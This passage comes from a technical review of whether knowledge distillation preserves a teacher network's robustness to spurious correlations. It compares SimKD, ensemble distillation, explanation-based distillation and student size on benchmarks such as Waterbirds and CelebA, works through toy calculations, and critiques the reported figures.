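The student with the teacher's last layer did worst on landbirds on water, which is not the rarest group. The teacher also did worst on that group, so Lee and Lee suggest that a student with the teacher's last layer follows the teacher's behaviour more faithfully. However, the teacher's scores on the two conflicting groups differed by only 0.2 points, which is far too little to support the idea.

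On CelebA, the SimKD student matched its teacher closely in every group:

| Group | Teacher | SimKD student |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Non-blond men | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Blond women | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Blond men | 90.7% | 89.0% |

The two datasets are skewed in different ways, which may explain part of the contrast. In Waterbirds, both backgrounds predict the bird well. In CelebA, being male predicts non-blond hair, but about a quarter of the women in the training set are blond, so a student can't predict a woman's hair colour from her gender. To match the teacher's features for women, it has to use the hair itself, and it can then use the hair for men too. This does not explain why SimKD beat output distillation, whose students were trained on the same images.

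SimKD's advantage on CelebA also depended on the teacher. When Lee and Lee replaced the group DRO teachers with JTT teachers, SimKD had lower worst-group accuracy than output distillation on both CelebA (73.9% vs. 76.7%) and Waterbirds (65.2% vs. 73.6%).

### Why a robust last layer is not enough

Copying the last layer was a reasonable idea in 2023, because Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that retraining only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network could make it robust on the standard benchmarks. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then tested whether group DRO gives a network better features or just a better last layer. They trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, some with ordinary training and others with group DRO, and then retrained the last layers on group-balanced images.

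| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Izmailov and colleagues found that, across six image and text datasets, none of the robust training methods they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layers had been retrained. Retraining the last layer did not improve the best group DRO models. They concluded that group DRO works mostly by giving better weights to features that ordinary training also learns. Lee and Lee inferred that the last layer of a group DRO teacher may hold much of the information that makes the teacher robust, and that a student could benefit from a copy of that layer.

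The weak point in this inference is that the earlier experiments fitted every last layer to its own network's features. A student's features only approximate the teacher's, and the approximation errors can depend on the background.

The toy case from the previous section, where c = ±1 stands for the bird and s = ±1 for the background, makes this concrete. Suppose the teacher has two final features, c and s, and its last layer gives them weights of 4 and 0. Its score is 4c, so it ignores the background completely. Now suppose the student copies the background feature exactly, but its version of the bird feature is

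u = 0.4c + 0.6s

When the bird and the background agree, u equals c. They disagree in only 5% of the training images, where u is off by 1.2, so the average squared error is 0.05 × 1.2², or 0.072. This is small compared with the error of 1 for a feature that is always zero. But for a waterbird on land, u is −0.2 and the copied last layer gives a score of −0.8, which means "landbird". The background still affects the score through the bird feature, even though the copied layer gives no weight to the background feature.

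Retraining the last layer would fix this student. Weights of 10 on u and −6 on s give 10(0.4c + 0.6s) − 6s = 4c, exactly the teacher's score. The student's features are sufficient, but they need different last-layer weights from the teacher's.

Results from a second laboratory fit this account. Kenfack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the Waterbirds labels alone, then retrained its last layer on group-balanced images. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, about 15 points above Lee and Lee's SimKD student, which used a copied last layer. The two experiments differ in other ways, including how they used the images with group labels. Retraining the SimKD student's last layer would be a cleaner test, but Lee and Lee did not do this.

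SimKD's loss may also focus the student's training on the wrong features. With two labels, the teacher's decision depends on only one weighted sum of its features, but SimKD trains the student to match all 2,048, including some that carry information about the background. Izmailov and colleagues could recover the Waterbirds background from the final features of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. If a group DRO teacher's features are similar, SimKD trains the student to reproduce information about the background as well as the bird. Output distillation doesn't require the student to match these features, and SubDistill reduces the problem by selecting the directions that matter to the teacher's decision.

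The SimKD result looks even worse given the student's starting point. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer on group-balanced images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. Lee and Lee's ResNet-18 students also began with ImageNet weights, so they probably had useful bird features before distillation. The same finding may explain why Lee and Lee's feature matching on ImageNet images worked so well for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well a method learns features.

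Some evidence suggests that the final features are the right ones to match. Lee and Lee plotted their Waterbirds teacher's activations at three depths. The earliest layer grouped the images by background, and the next still did not separate the two kinds of bird. Only the final features grouped the images by bird type regardless of background. The SimKD student's plot had more images between the two classes than the teacher's. Lee and Lee attribute this to the small number of conflicting images, which gives the student little practice at matching the teacher on them.

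But Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. A classifier they trained on selected features from all layers had significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. They did not study distillation.

### Students of ten teachers

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, usually by averaging or voting. It tends to be more accurate than its members but takes a lot of compute to run, so developers sometimes distil it into one small student. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou (2024) tested whether such students are robust.

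Their teachers were ten ResNet-50s for each image dataset and ten BERTs for CivilComments. Each teacher had ordinary training with its own random seed, and the researchers then retrained its last layer on half of the validation set, drawing equally from the groups. The students were ResNet-18s and DistilBERTs that learned from the teachers' outputs alone (α = 1, τ = 4). The researchers compared three established ways of combining the teachers:

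- Averaging uses the mean of the teachers' softened probabilities as the student's target.
- Random switching uses one randomly chosen teacher for each batch of training examples.
- AE-KD (adaptive ensemble knowledge distillation) works out how each teacher would change the student's parameters and looks for an update that suits most of the teachers.

The table shows average and worst-group accuracy in per cent, each the mean of three runs. The last row is for a student-sized network trained on the labels without a teacher, then given the same last-layer retraining as the teachers.

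| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teachers | 94.2 / 90.9 | 93.7 / 90.1 | 85.9 / 77.9 |
| Student, averaging | 90.8 / 82.9 | 92.4 / 83.4 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
| Student, random switching | 89.6 / 77.3 | 92.5 / 85.1 | 91.0 / 74.2 |
| Student, AE-KD | 90.9 / 85.0 | 92.3 / 87.5 | 90.7 / 74.8 |
| Small network, no teacher | 91.4 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 88.9 | 85.7 / 76.5 |

Every student has lower worst-group accuracy than its teachers, by 6 to 14 points on Waterbirds, 3 to 7 on CelebA and 3 to 4 on CivilComments. On CivilComments the students' average accuracy is about five points higher than the teachers', so the group gap grows from 8 points to 16 or 17. Lee and Lee's results at α = 0.5 show the same pattern, but here the students never used true labels. The teachers had already trained on these comments, so their outputs may have closely matched the training labels,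 and learning from those outputs would then be much like learning from the labels. Kenfack and colleagues do not report the teachers' training accuracy, so this is a guess.

In a separate comparison with five teachers on Waterbirds, averaging lost accuracy only on images whose background conflicts with the bird. The student was 10.0 points less accurate than its teachers on waterbirds on land and 6.9 points less accurate on landbirds on water. It was 1.3 points more accurate on landbirds on land and equal to them on waterbirds on water.

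With the usual distillation loss, averaging the teachers' probabilities and switching randomly between teachers train the student on the same objective. Averaging the probabilities gives the same gradient as averaging the losses from the separate teachers, and a randomly chosen teacher gives that gradient on average, but with more noise. Random switching did worse on Waterbirds and slightly better on CelebA, which suggests that noise in training matters but gives no reason to expect either method to be more robust in general.

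The small network without a teacher (last row) has higher worst-group accuracy than every distilled student in the table on every dataset, although its lead over AE-KD on Waterbirds and CelebA is within the variation between runs. It uses no more group labels than the teachers did, so a developer who has a small group-balanced set could retrain the small network's last layer directly and skip the ten teachers. AGRE-KD, which Kenfack and colleagues propose, gives more weight to the less biased teachers and does better than the small network without a teacher on the image datasets.

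### How much of the robustness comes from the teachers

Kenfack and colleagues also distilled the same ten networks before retraining their last layers, a comparison missing from Lee and Lee's experiments. The table shows the student's worst-group accuracy with averaging, next to that of a small network trained only on the labels, without retraining.

| Dataset | Labels alone | Ten ordinary teachers | Ten robust teachers |
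|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.1% | 46.4% | 82.9% |
| CelebA | 32.3% | 28.8% | 83.4% |
| CivilComments | 75.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On the image datasets, retraining the teachers' last layers raised the student's worst-group accuracy by 36.5 and 54.6 points, with nothing else about the student's training changed. This is strong evidence that a teacher's robustness can transfer through its outputs. The gains over ordinary training are unlikely to come from just having a teacher, since students of ordinary teachers did no better than networks trained on the labels, and did almost eight points worse on Waterbirds.

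In ensembles of five teachers, the students' worst-group accuracy also rose with the number of robust teachers (those with a retrained last layer), regardless of how the teachers were combined.

The CivilComments results are weak evidence either way, because retraining raised the teachers' own worst-group accuracy only from 75.9% to 77.9%, which left little extra robustness to pass on. The ordinary DistilBERT here had a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 57.5% in Lee and Lee's experiments, so it is unsafe to compare the two papers' CivilComments scores.

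Kenfack and colleagues also varied the temperature, using five ResNet-50 teachers and a ResNet-18 student. Worst-group accuracy tended to rise with temperature up to about τ = 10 on Waterbirds and τ = 8 on CelebA, then level off or fall. This agrees with Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's results for demographic groups. Kenfack and colleagues do not state whether the teachers in this test had retrained last layers.

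### Is the loss due to having several teachers?

Kenfack and colleagues conclude that ensemble distillation can amplify the differences between groups. Their students clearly lost worst-group accuracy, but the experiments can't show that the number of teachers was responsible, because the smallest ensemble had five teachers and no student was trained with only one.

The closest single-teacher comparison is Lee and Lee's output distillation, which used one group DRO teacher and the same network sizes, temperature and teacher weight as Kenfack and colleagues. Lee and Lee's students lost 5.9 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 6.3 on CelebA. Kenfack and colleagues averaged over ten teachers, and their students lost 8.0 and 6.7 points. However, the two studies trained their teachers differently, and only Lee and Lee tuned their students' settings. Either could easily explain gaps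 this small, so using several teachers probably neither helps nor harms robustness very much.

Kenfack and colleagues report that larger ensembles, of up to 50 teachers, generally improved both average and worst-group accuracy, except with random switching, which got worse. But in their published CelebA scores for averaging, worst-group accuracy fell from 87.5% with five teachers to 83.4% with ten. That drop is several times the reported standard deviations, so results may vary more between experiments than those deviations imply.

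The paper also argues against ensemble distillation by comparing it with ensembles that vote. With retrained last layers, an ensemble of networks described as student-sized reached worst-group accuracies of 90.0% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, well above the distilled students. However, the ensemble's Waterbirds scores and standard deviations are identical in the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 student experiments, so it is unclear how large its members were. If they were ResNet-50s, voting added nothing, because a single ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer already scored 90.9%. Kenfack and colleagues themselves attribute the students' losses to their smaller size, not to the number of teachers.

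### Matching the teacher's explanations

In *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) train a student to match heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to the teacher's score. Heatmaps can distinguish a student that uses the bird from one that uses the background, even if the two students' outputs always agree, because they show which pixels each score came from.

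The version that worked best uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the network's score for one class and divides that score among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then repeats this down to the pixels. Leaving out bias terms, the share of unit j is

R_j = Σᵢ [w_ji · a_j / (zᵢ + ε·sign(zᵢ))] · Rᵢ

where a_j is the unit's activation, w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit i in the layer above, zᵢ is the total input to unit i, and Rᵢ is the share already assigned to unit i. The small number ε keeps the division stable. The student then minimises the difference between the two heatmaps:

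‖h_T − h_S‖₁ / √(‖h_T‖₁ · ‖h_S‖₁)

The numerator sums the absolute pixel differences, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the heatmaps. Bassi and colleagues compute this ratio at several resolutions. On average, they explain the teacher's top class for half of the images and another class chosen at random for the rest, so that the student also learns what leads the teacher to reject a class.

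In most of their experiments, the student has a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, an idea they take from Lee and Lee. For one difficult task, they instead trained the student's last layer by output distillation and its other layers only on the heatmaps. Training the same layers on both losses would have meant choosing a weight to balance the two losses, and choosing it well requires images without the shortcut.

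The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which every training image contained the shortcut:

- **Coloured MNIST** has handwritten digits, with one colour for each digit. The ResNet-34 teacher had trained on randomly coloured digits, and the student was a ResNet-18.
- **DogsWithTies** has two dog breeds, one with red neckties and the other with purple bow ties. The teacher was CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and the student was a ResNet-18 with random initial weights.
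- **COCO-on-Places** has nine kinds of object pasted onto scenery that depends on the object. The teacher saw the images with random noise in place of the scenery, while a student of the same size saw the originals.

Each cell below gives two accuracies, first on test images without the familiar shortcut and then on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class. "Attention" is attention transfer at the last convolutional layer.

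| Training | Coloured MNIST | DogsWithTies | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98.7 / 98.7 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 71.4 / 71.4 |
| LRP heatmaps | 98.2 / 98.3 | 81.2 / 77.2 | 71.0 / 69.2 |
| Output distillation | 92.6 / 87.3 | 80.2 / 75.2 | 60.7 / 52.4 |
| Feature distillation | 92.1 / 85.1 | 51.5 / 53.5 | 68.1 / 65.2 |
| Attention | not tested | 80.2 / 78.2 | 62.3 / 57.4 |
| Ordinary training | 16.9 / 0.2 | 78.2 / 62.4 | 20.6 / 9.8 |

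LRP students kept nearly all of the teacher's accuracy on Coloured MNIST and COCO-on-Places, even when the shortcut was misleading. On DogsWithTies, their accuracy was far below the teacher's and about level with output distillation and attention. That test set has only 101 images, so their two-point lead over output distillation is a difference of two images.

Feature distillation again had no consistent advantage over output distillation. It was 12.8 points better on COCO-on-Places with misleading scenery, slightly worse on Coloured MNIST, and close to chance on DogsWithTies. Bassi and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features describe far more than dog breeds, and that a small network can't learn to copy them from only 160 training images.

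Output distillation did much better on Coloured MNIST than in Chormai and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell as low as 24% when every training image had a digit in the corner. This is possibly because the teacher's ten probabilities vary with a digit's shape. A seven that resembles a one gets different probabilities from a clear seven, and the student can't predict the difference from the colour.

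The result was sensitive to the learning rate, however. At 0.001 instead of 0.01, the drop in accuracy from familiar to misleading colours grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points for output distillation and from 14.8 to 40 points for feature distillation. It stayed at about one point for LRP. At the higher rate, the students trained by output and feature distillation classified almost every digit correctly when the colours were familiar, so testing them on a validation set with those colours would reveal little about how much they relied on colour.

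The paper also reports that LRP distillation beat group DRO, which scored 40.3% on Coloured MNIST with misleading colours. This comparison is weak evidence about the training methods because the group DRO score comes from an earlier paper, where 20% of the training images lacked the shortcut and the model had no teacher. The LRP student learned from a teacher that had seen the digits in random colours.

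Other kinds of explanation were less reliable. Matching the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, a form of Jacobian matching, gave 87.7% on Coloured MNIST with misleading colours, about the same as output distillation. On COCO-on-Places, training did not converge properly, and the student reached only 28.1% even on familiar scenery. LRP converged there, but it took 10,000 passes through 7,200 small images, or 70 to 80 hours on one graphics card.

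## Does a smaller student lose more, and does the teacher's debiasing method matter?

Smaller students usually lose more worst-group accuracy. Kenfack and colleagues' ResNet-50 students nearly matched their ResNet-50 teachers on Waterbirds, while ResNet-18 students with the same kind of teacher fell eight points short. Limited capacity is only part of the reason, because a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher can do better than those students. The teacher's debiasing method also matters, but researchers have not found one that transfers best on every dataset.

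### How limited capacity can create reliance on the shortcut

The student in the earlier toy cases could recognise the bird perfectly. In the next case, which is also hypothetical, the student is too small to do so.

As before, c = ±1 stands for the bird, s = ±1 for the background, and the two agree in 95% of the training images. The teacher's score is 4c. The student sees only an unreliable version of the bird, u, which equals c 90% of the time and −c otherwise, whatever the background. Its score is a·u + b·s. The smallest average squared difference from the teacher's score is where

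a + 0.72b = 3.2

0.72a + b = 3.6

The correlation with c is 0.8 for u and 0.9 for s. Their product is 0.72, and multiplying each by 4 gives the right-hand sides.

The solution is a ≈ 1.26 and b ≈ 2.69. Because b is larger than a, the background always determines the student's prediction, which is correct exactly when the background matches the bird. The student's average accuracy is 95% with the training weights, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. A student that used only u would score 90% on every group, but its average squared error would be 5.76 instead of 2.27, so minimising the distillation loss leads the student to use the shortcut even though the teacher never does.

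In the earlier case with 5% conflicting images, the best solution did not use the background, and the student needed only enough training to reach it. Here, longer training or more images of the same kind would change nothing.

A slightly larger student, for which u was right 96% of the time, would learn a ≈ 2.22 and b ≈ 1.76 and score 96% on every group. Average accuracy would rise by one point and worst-group accuracy by 96 points, because the student would recognise birds more reliably than the background predicts them. Real networks combine many features, so the change should be more gradual. With balanced data, where the background matched the bird only half the time, the best solution would be a = 3.2 and b = 0, and even the smaller student would score 90% on every group.

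### Students of the same size as their teachers

Kenfack and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by repeating their experiments on ensembles of ten ResNet-50 teachers, this time with ResNet-50 students instead of ResNet-18 students. The table gives the worst-group accuracies (%) of both.

| Training | Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
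| Robust teachers, averaging | 82.9 | 90.2 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Robust teachers, random switching | 77.3 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 87.9 |
| Robust teachers, AE-KD | 85.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Ordinary teachers, averaging | 46.4 | 63.7 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| No teacher, last layer retrained | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| No teacher, labels only | 54.1 | 65.6 | 32.3 | 37.5 |

With robust teachers and averaging, the larger student gained 7.3 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CelebA. It also gained with the other two methods, by as much as 13 points with random switching on Waterbirds. Results differed much less across the three methods with the larger student, so the choice of method seems to matter mainly when the student is small.

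Kenfack and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 students and report that worst-group accuracy tends to rise with student size. They show these results only in a plot without numbers, so it is hard to judge how much of the gain comes from the step to ResNet-34 and how much from the step to ResNet-50.

The paper also reports that most methods match or outperform the teachers when the student is equally large. On Waterbirds, averaging comes within 0.7 points of the teachers' 90.9%. On CelebA, the paper gives two worst-group accuracies for the debiased ResNet-50 teachers, 90.1% in the table for ResNet-18 students and 88.2% in the table for ResNet-50 students. The averaged ResNet-50 student is therefore either 1.8 points below its teachers or 0.1 above them. Both tables give the same standard deviation, 1.68, so one of the scores may be a misprint.

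The paper attributes the ResNet-18 students' losses to their smaller capacity. But with last-layer retraining and no teacher, ResNet-18 scored only 4.2 points lower than the larger network on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA, so something about learning from the larger teachers must have added to the students' losses.

A ResNet-50 student's similarity to its teachers, as well as its greater capacity, may help it match them. It has the same layers and, like them, starts with weights pretrained on ImageNet. Distilling robust ResNet-18 teachers into ResNet-18 students would help separate the effects of similarity and capacity, but Kenfack and colleagues do not report that experiment.

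Distillation from ordinary teachers also hurt the larger student less. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18 student scored 7.7 points lower than the same network trained on the labels, while the ResNet-50 student scored 1.9 points lower. On CelebA, the differences were 3.5 and 2.2 points.

The experiment with digits pasted onto photographs of wading birds also suggests that similarity between teacher and student matters. Without digits, Chormai and colleagues' three output-only students were almost equally accurate, so all three had enough capacity to recognise the birds. With digits on every image, the student in the ResNet-18 pair, whose two networks were the most alike, lost the least accuracy. Capacity in the sense of the toy case does not explain this difference. The pairs also differed in architecture and teacher size, so it is impossible to single out one cause.

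### Eight debiasing methods at five sizes

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest study of model size and debiasing method. They used BERT and T5 for text, and ResNets and vision transformers for images, each in five sizes from "tiny" to "large". The BERT models ranged from two to 24 layers, and the ResNets from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. They distilled teachers into students of every size up to the teacher's own and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

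The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and QQP. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and the shortcut is that questions with many words in common are usually paraphrases. The measure of robustness was worst-group accuracy for images and, for text, performance on separate test sets built so that the shortcuts fail. These test sets were HANS for MultiNLI and, for QQP, PAWS, which contains sentence pairs made by scrambling words. The paper calls both measures "out-of-domain" and performance on the normal test set "in-domain".

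Besides ordinary training, the study covered eight debiasing methods. Three of the methods for text use a product of experts, which trains the main model together with a deliberately biased one:

- HypothesisOnly-PoE trains the biased model on just one sentence of each pair.
- WeakLearner-PoE uses a two-layer BERT as the biased model.
- AttentionPoE applies the idea to the attention weights of the token that summarises the text for the classifier.

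During training, a product of experts multiplies the main model's and the biased model's probabilities for each label, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are two labels and the biased model gives the correct one 95%, the combined prediction is 95% even when the main model gives each label 50%. Learning the same shortcut would therefore reduce the main model's training loss only slightly. Only the main model is used in testing.

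KernelWhitening, also for text, is meant to separate robust from spurious features in sentence representations. The image methods were last-layer retraining, σ-Damp and PerSampleGrad. σ-Damp changes the temperature of the training loss to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and PerSampleGrad samples examples according to the size of the gradient each produces in a biased model. The paper also lists CurriculumDebiasing but does not describe it.

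Unlike Lee and Lee's students, these students were trained with the debiasing method and the teacher at the same time. The results therefore show the effect of adding a teacher to debiased training, but don't directly test whether a teacher can replace debiasing. The paper also doesn't report the teacher weight or temperature, although Lee and Lee's results suggest that the teacher weight has a large effect.

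### Distilled students against teachers and undistilled networks

On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers in-domain and 7.3 points below them out-of-domain. Students close to their teachers in size lost less. This is partly inevitable, because networks of similar size tend to have similar accuracy even without distillation.

Comparing the student with a debiased network of its own size avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues found that distillation raised in-domain performance but did not improve robustness. On text, distilled students and networks trained without a teacher differed by at most about one point out-of-domain. For the image datasets, the table shows the worst-group accuracy of the network without a teacher minus that of the distilled student, in points. A positive number means that the teacher made the student less robust.

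| Teacher | Tiny student | Small student | Medium student | Base student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 | | | | |
| Small | 1.6 | 0.6 | | | |
| Medium | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Base | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | |
| Large | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The teacher lowered worst-group accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations. The average loss was 0.6 points when teacher and student were the same size and 2.8 when the teacher was larger. This comparison supports the importance of similar size better than the raw difference between teachers and students does. In their ICML abstract, Cheng and colleagues describe the same finding more favourably, saying that distillation transfers debiasing effectively between models of similar size.

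A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. For the tiny student, the loss grew from 0.5 to 7.5 points as the teacher grew from tiny to base, but it was only 1.9 points with the largest teacher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student cannot learn everything a much larger teacher has learned, and that combining distillation with a debiasing loss function makes training harder. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the loss shrank with the largest teacher. The published averages have no measure of spread, so part of this pattern may be noise.

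The researchers also found that the tiny student agreed less with its teacher as the teacher grew, but agreement alone is a poor guide to robustness, as explained earlier. Some students were right where their teachers were wrong, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that students can acquire new debiasing abilities. But any two imperfect networks will make some different errors, so this interpretation needs stronger evidence.

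Distilled students were also more confident than undistilled ones, and the paper links this overconfidence to poor out-of-domain performance. But confidence alone does not change which label a network ranks first, so it cannot directly explain a loss of accuracy.

### How much does the debiasing method matter?

Among the text methods, HypothesisOnly-PoE and WeakLearner-PoE produced similar changes between teacher and student, while KernelWhitening behaved differently. KernelWhitening and WeakLearner-PoE were particularly sensitive to network size and random seed. Across the text methods, teachers generally outperformed their students out of domain by zero to five points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to predict this loss, but a range that wide would be of limited use.

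The difference between teachers and students also varied more with student size on "transfer" tests than on the shortcut tests. Transfer tests contain the same task from another source, such as the SNLI dataset for models trained on MultiNLI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger students may become more prone to some biases and more resistant to others. However, a transfer test also measures how well a model handles unfamiliar text, so a change there need not involve a shortcut.

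Their study does not include group DRO or JTT. Combining the results of Lee and Lee with those of Kenfack and colleagues gives a rough comparison for output distillation into a ResNet-18 at α = 1:

| Teacher's debiasing method | Loss on Waterbirds | Loss on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining, ten teachers | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| JTT | 12.4 | 0.5 |

JTT had the largest loss in points of worst-group accuracy on one dataset and the smallest on the other, where its teacher was much less robust. A developer therefore cannot choose a debiasing method from the teacher's worst-group accuracy alone, or assume that the method that transferred best on one dataset will transfer best on another.

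### Evidence from inside the networks

Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss in the networks' internal activations. They compared every layer of the student with every layer of the teacher using centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Matching rows of X and Y hold the two layers' activations for the same example, with the averages subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

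The students' early, middle and late layers resembled the corresponding layers of their teachers on in-domain examples, but the middle and late layers matched less well on out-of-domain examples. This fits the argument that students can imitate a teacher on familiar data by different means. But the mismatch may not cause the errors, because a student that relies on a shortcut would probably have different activations in its later layers anyway.

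Cheng and colleagues also used circuit discovery, which estimates how much each attention head and each MLP layer (the fully connected part of a transformer block) contributes to the output. Attention heads had a moderately positive effect in the teachers but a negative effect in the distilled students. The researchers conclude that distillation reversed the effect, but attention heads also had a negative effect in the networks trained without a teacher, so the reversal may come from the smaller network size. The clearer effect of distillation was a shift in reliance from attention heads to MLP layers. The researchers claim to pinpoint the internal cause of the loss of robustness, but they would need to change these components and measure the effect to show this.

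### Three possible remedies

Cheng and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the difference between students and teachers:

1. Better training data. For images, they used training and validation sets in which all groups were equally large. For text, they used data that other researchers had generated and filtered to weaken spurious correlations. Both the teacher and the student trained on the new data.
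2. Stepwise distillation. The largest teacher trains a student one size smaller, which then teaches the next size down, and so on.
3. Starting from the teacher's weights. A student of the same size begins as a copy of its teacher, and a smaller student begins with the teacher's first few layers.

The table shows how many points the student scored below its teacher, averaged over datasets and networks. The last column is the out-of-domain difference minus the in-domain difference.

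| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Published difference in "spurious gap" | Difference by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The paper defines the spurious gap as in-domain minus out-of-domain performance, but its published gap figures do not fit that definition. If a student loses 5.1 points in-domain and 7.3 out-of-domain, its gap is 2.2 points wider than its teacher's, but the paper reports 12.7. In every row, the published figure is slightly larger than the sum of the two differences.

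Adding the two differences would be correct if they had opposite signs, which roughly fits the paper's other comparison. Relative to networks without a teacher, standard distillation changed in-domain performance by 1.4 points, which the paper describes as a gain, and out-of-domain performance by 0.7. If the out-of-domain change was a loss, the gap widened by 2.1 points, close to the published 2.2. But teachers outperformed their students on both measures, so adding the differences between teachers and students does not give the change in the gap. Averaging absolute differences could not produce 12.7 either, if all three columns cover the same models, because the change in the gap could then be at most 12.4 points.

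The out-of-domain column is a safer basis for judging the remedies. Better data reduced the student's shortfall by 1.9 points, stepwise distillation by 1.4 and the teacher's weights by 0.8. These modest improvements are smaller than the 4.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points the paper reports for the spurious gap. With better data, the student's gap was 3.1 points wider than its teacher's, compared with 2.2 for standard distillation, because in-domain performance improved more than robustness did.

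Balancing the data also shrank the gap between distilled and undistilled students to 0.2 points, both in-domain and out-of-domain. A developer with enough group labels to balance an image dataset could therefore debias the small network without a teacher and expect about the same result. The text data are more useful here because filtering does not require group labels in the student's training set.

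Stepwise distillation avoids large differences in size, which fits the results in the earlier table, but it requires training up to three additional networks between the largest teacher and the smallest student. Starting from the teacher's weights is harder to evaluate because the paper does not explain how it handled differences in layer width. The five BERT models' layers range from 128 to 1,024 units wide, so a smaller model cannot directly use a larger one's layers.

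### When the student is the stronger model

If small students lose robustness because they lack capacity, a student more capable than its teacher might avoid the problem. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this case in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong pretrained model trained on a weaker model's predictions becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

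In their analysis, the teacher learns from labelled examples, where the minority group's share is η_ℓ, and then labels new examples for the student, where that share is η_u. The main result is that the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and the student has enough examples. If the shares differ, the student may do worse than its teacher, however many examples it has.

A special case makes the reason clearer. Suppose the two models represent the difference between the groups in unrelated ways, and the student has a practically unlimited number of examples. Up to a common factor, their errors are then

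teacher: p + m(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student: 1 + m(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here η_t is the minority share in the test data, m measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's features, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the teacher's group features. When η_u = η_ℓ, the student's error is 1, which is always lower than the teacher's. But if p = 2, m = 20, η_ℓ = 0.4, the test set is balanced, and the student's examples have a minority share of only 0.1, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8.

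In this model, unlike in the capacity toy case, both networks can represent the correct answer for every group, and even the weak teacher would learn it with unlimited labelled data. The weak teacher's errors come from having too few, noisy labels, and they are larger on groups that are rarer in its training data than in the test data.

Liu, Dong and Lei used five pretrained image networks, including ResNet-18 and much larger vision transformers. They froze every layer except the final classifier and formed ten teacher-student pairs, with the more accurate network as the student in each. "Stronger" therefore means more accurate, not necessarily larger. They measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, BFFHQ (face photographs in which age is linked to gender) and BG-COCO (their own set of images of cats and dogs against indoor and outdoor scenes).

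When the teacher was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's worst-group gain over its teacher in 29 of 30 combinations of network pair and dataset. This setting is the closest to distilling a robust teacher on skewed data, and the result indicates that even a stronger student benefits less from such a teacher when its own data are skewed.

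When the teacher had learned from skewed data, balancing only the student's data reduced the gain in 22 of the 30 combinations. Balanced data contain more of the minority examples on which such a teacher is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues' first remedy may therefore depend on giving balanced data to both networks.

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy for unequal shares that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again with a different loss:

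(1 − p^q)/q

In this formula, p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the usual cross-entropy. With a higher q, labels to which the student assigns a very low probability have less influence on training, which limits the damage from the teacher's mistakes.

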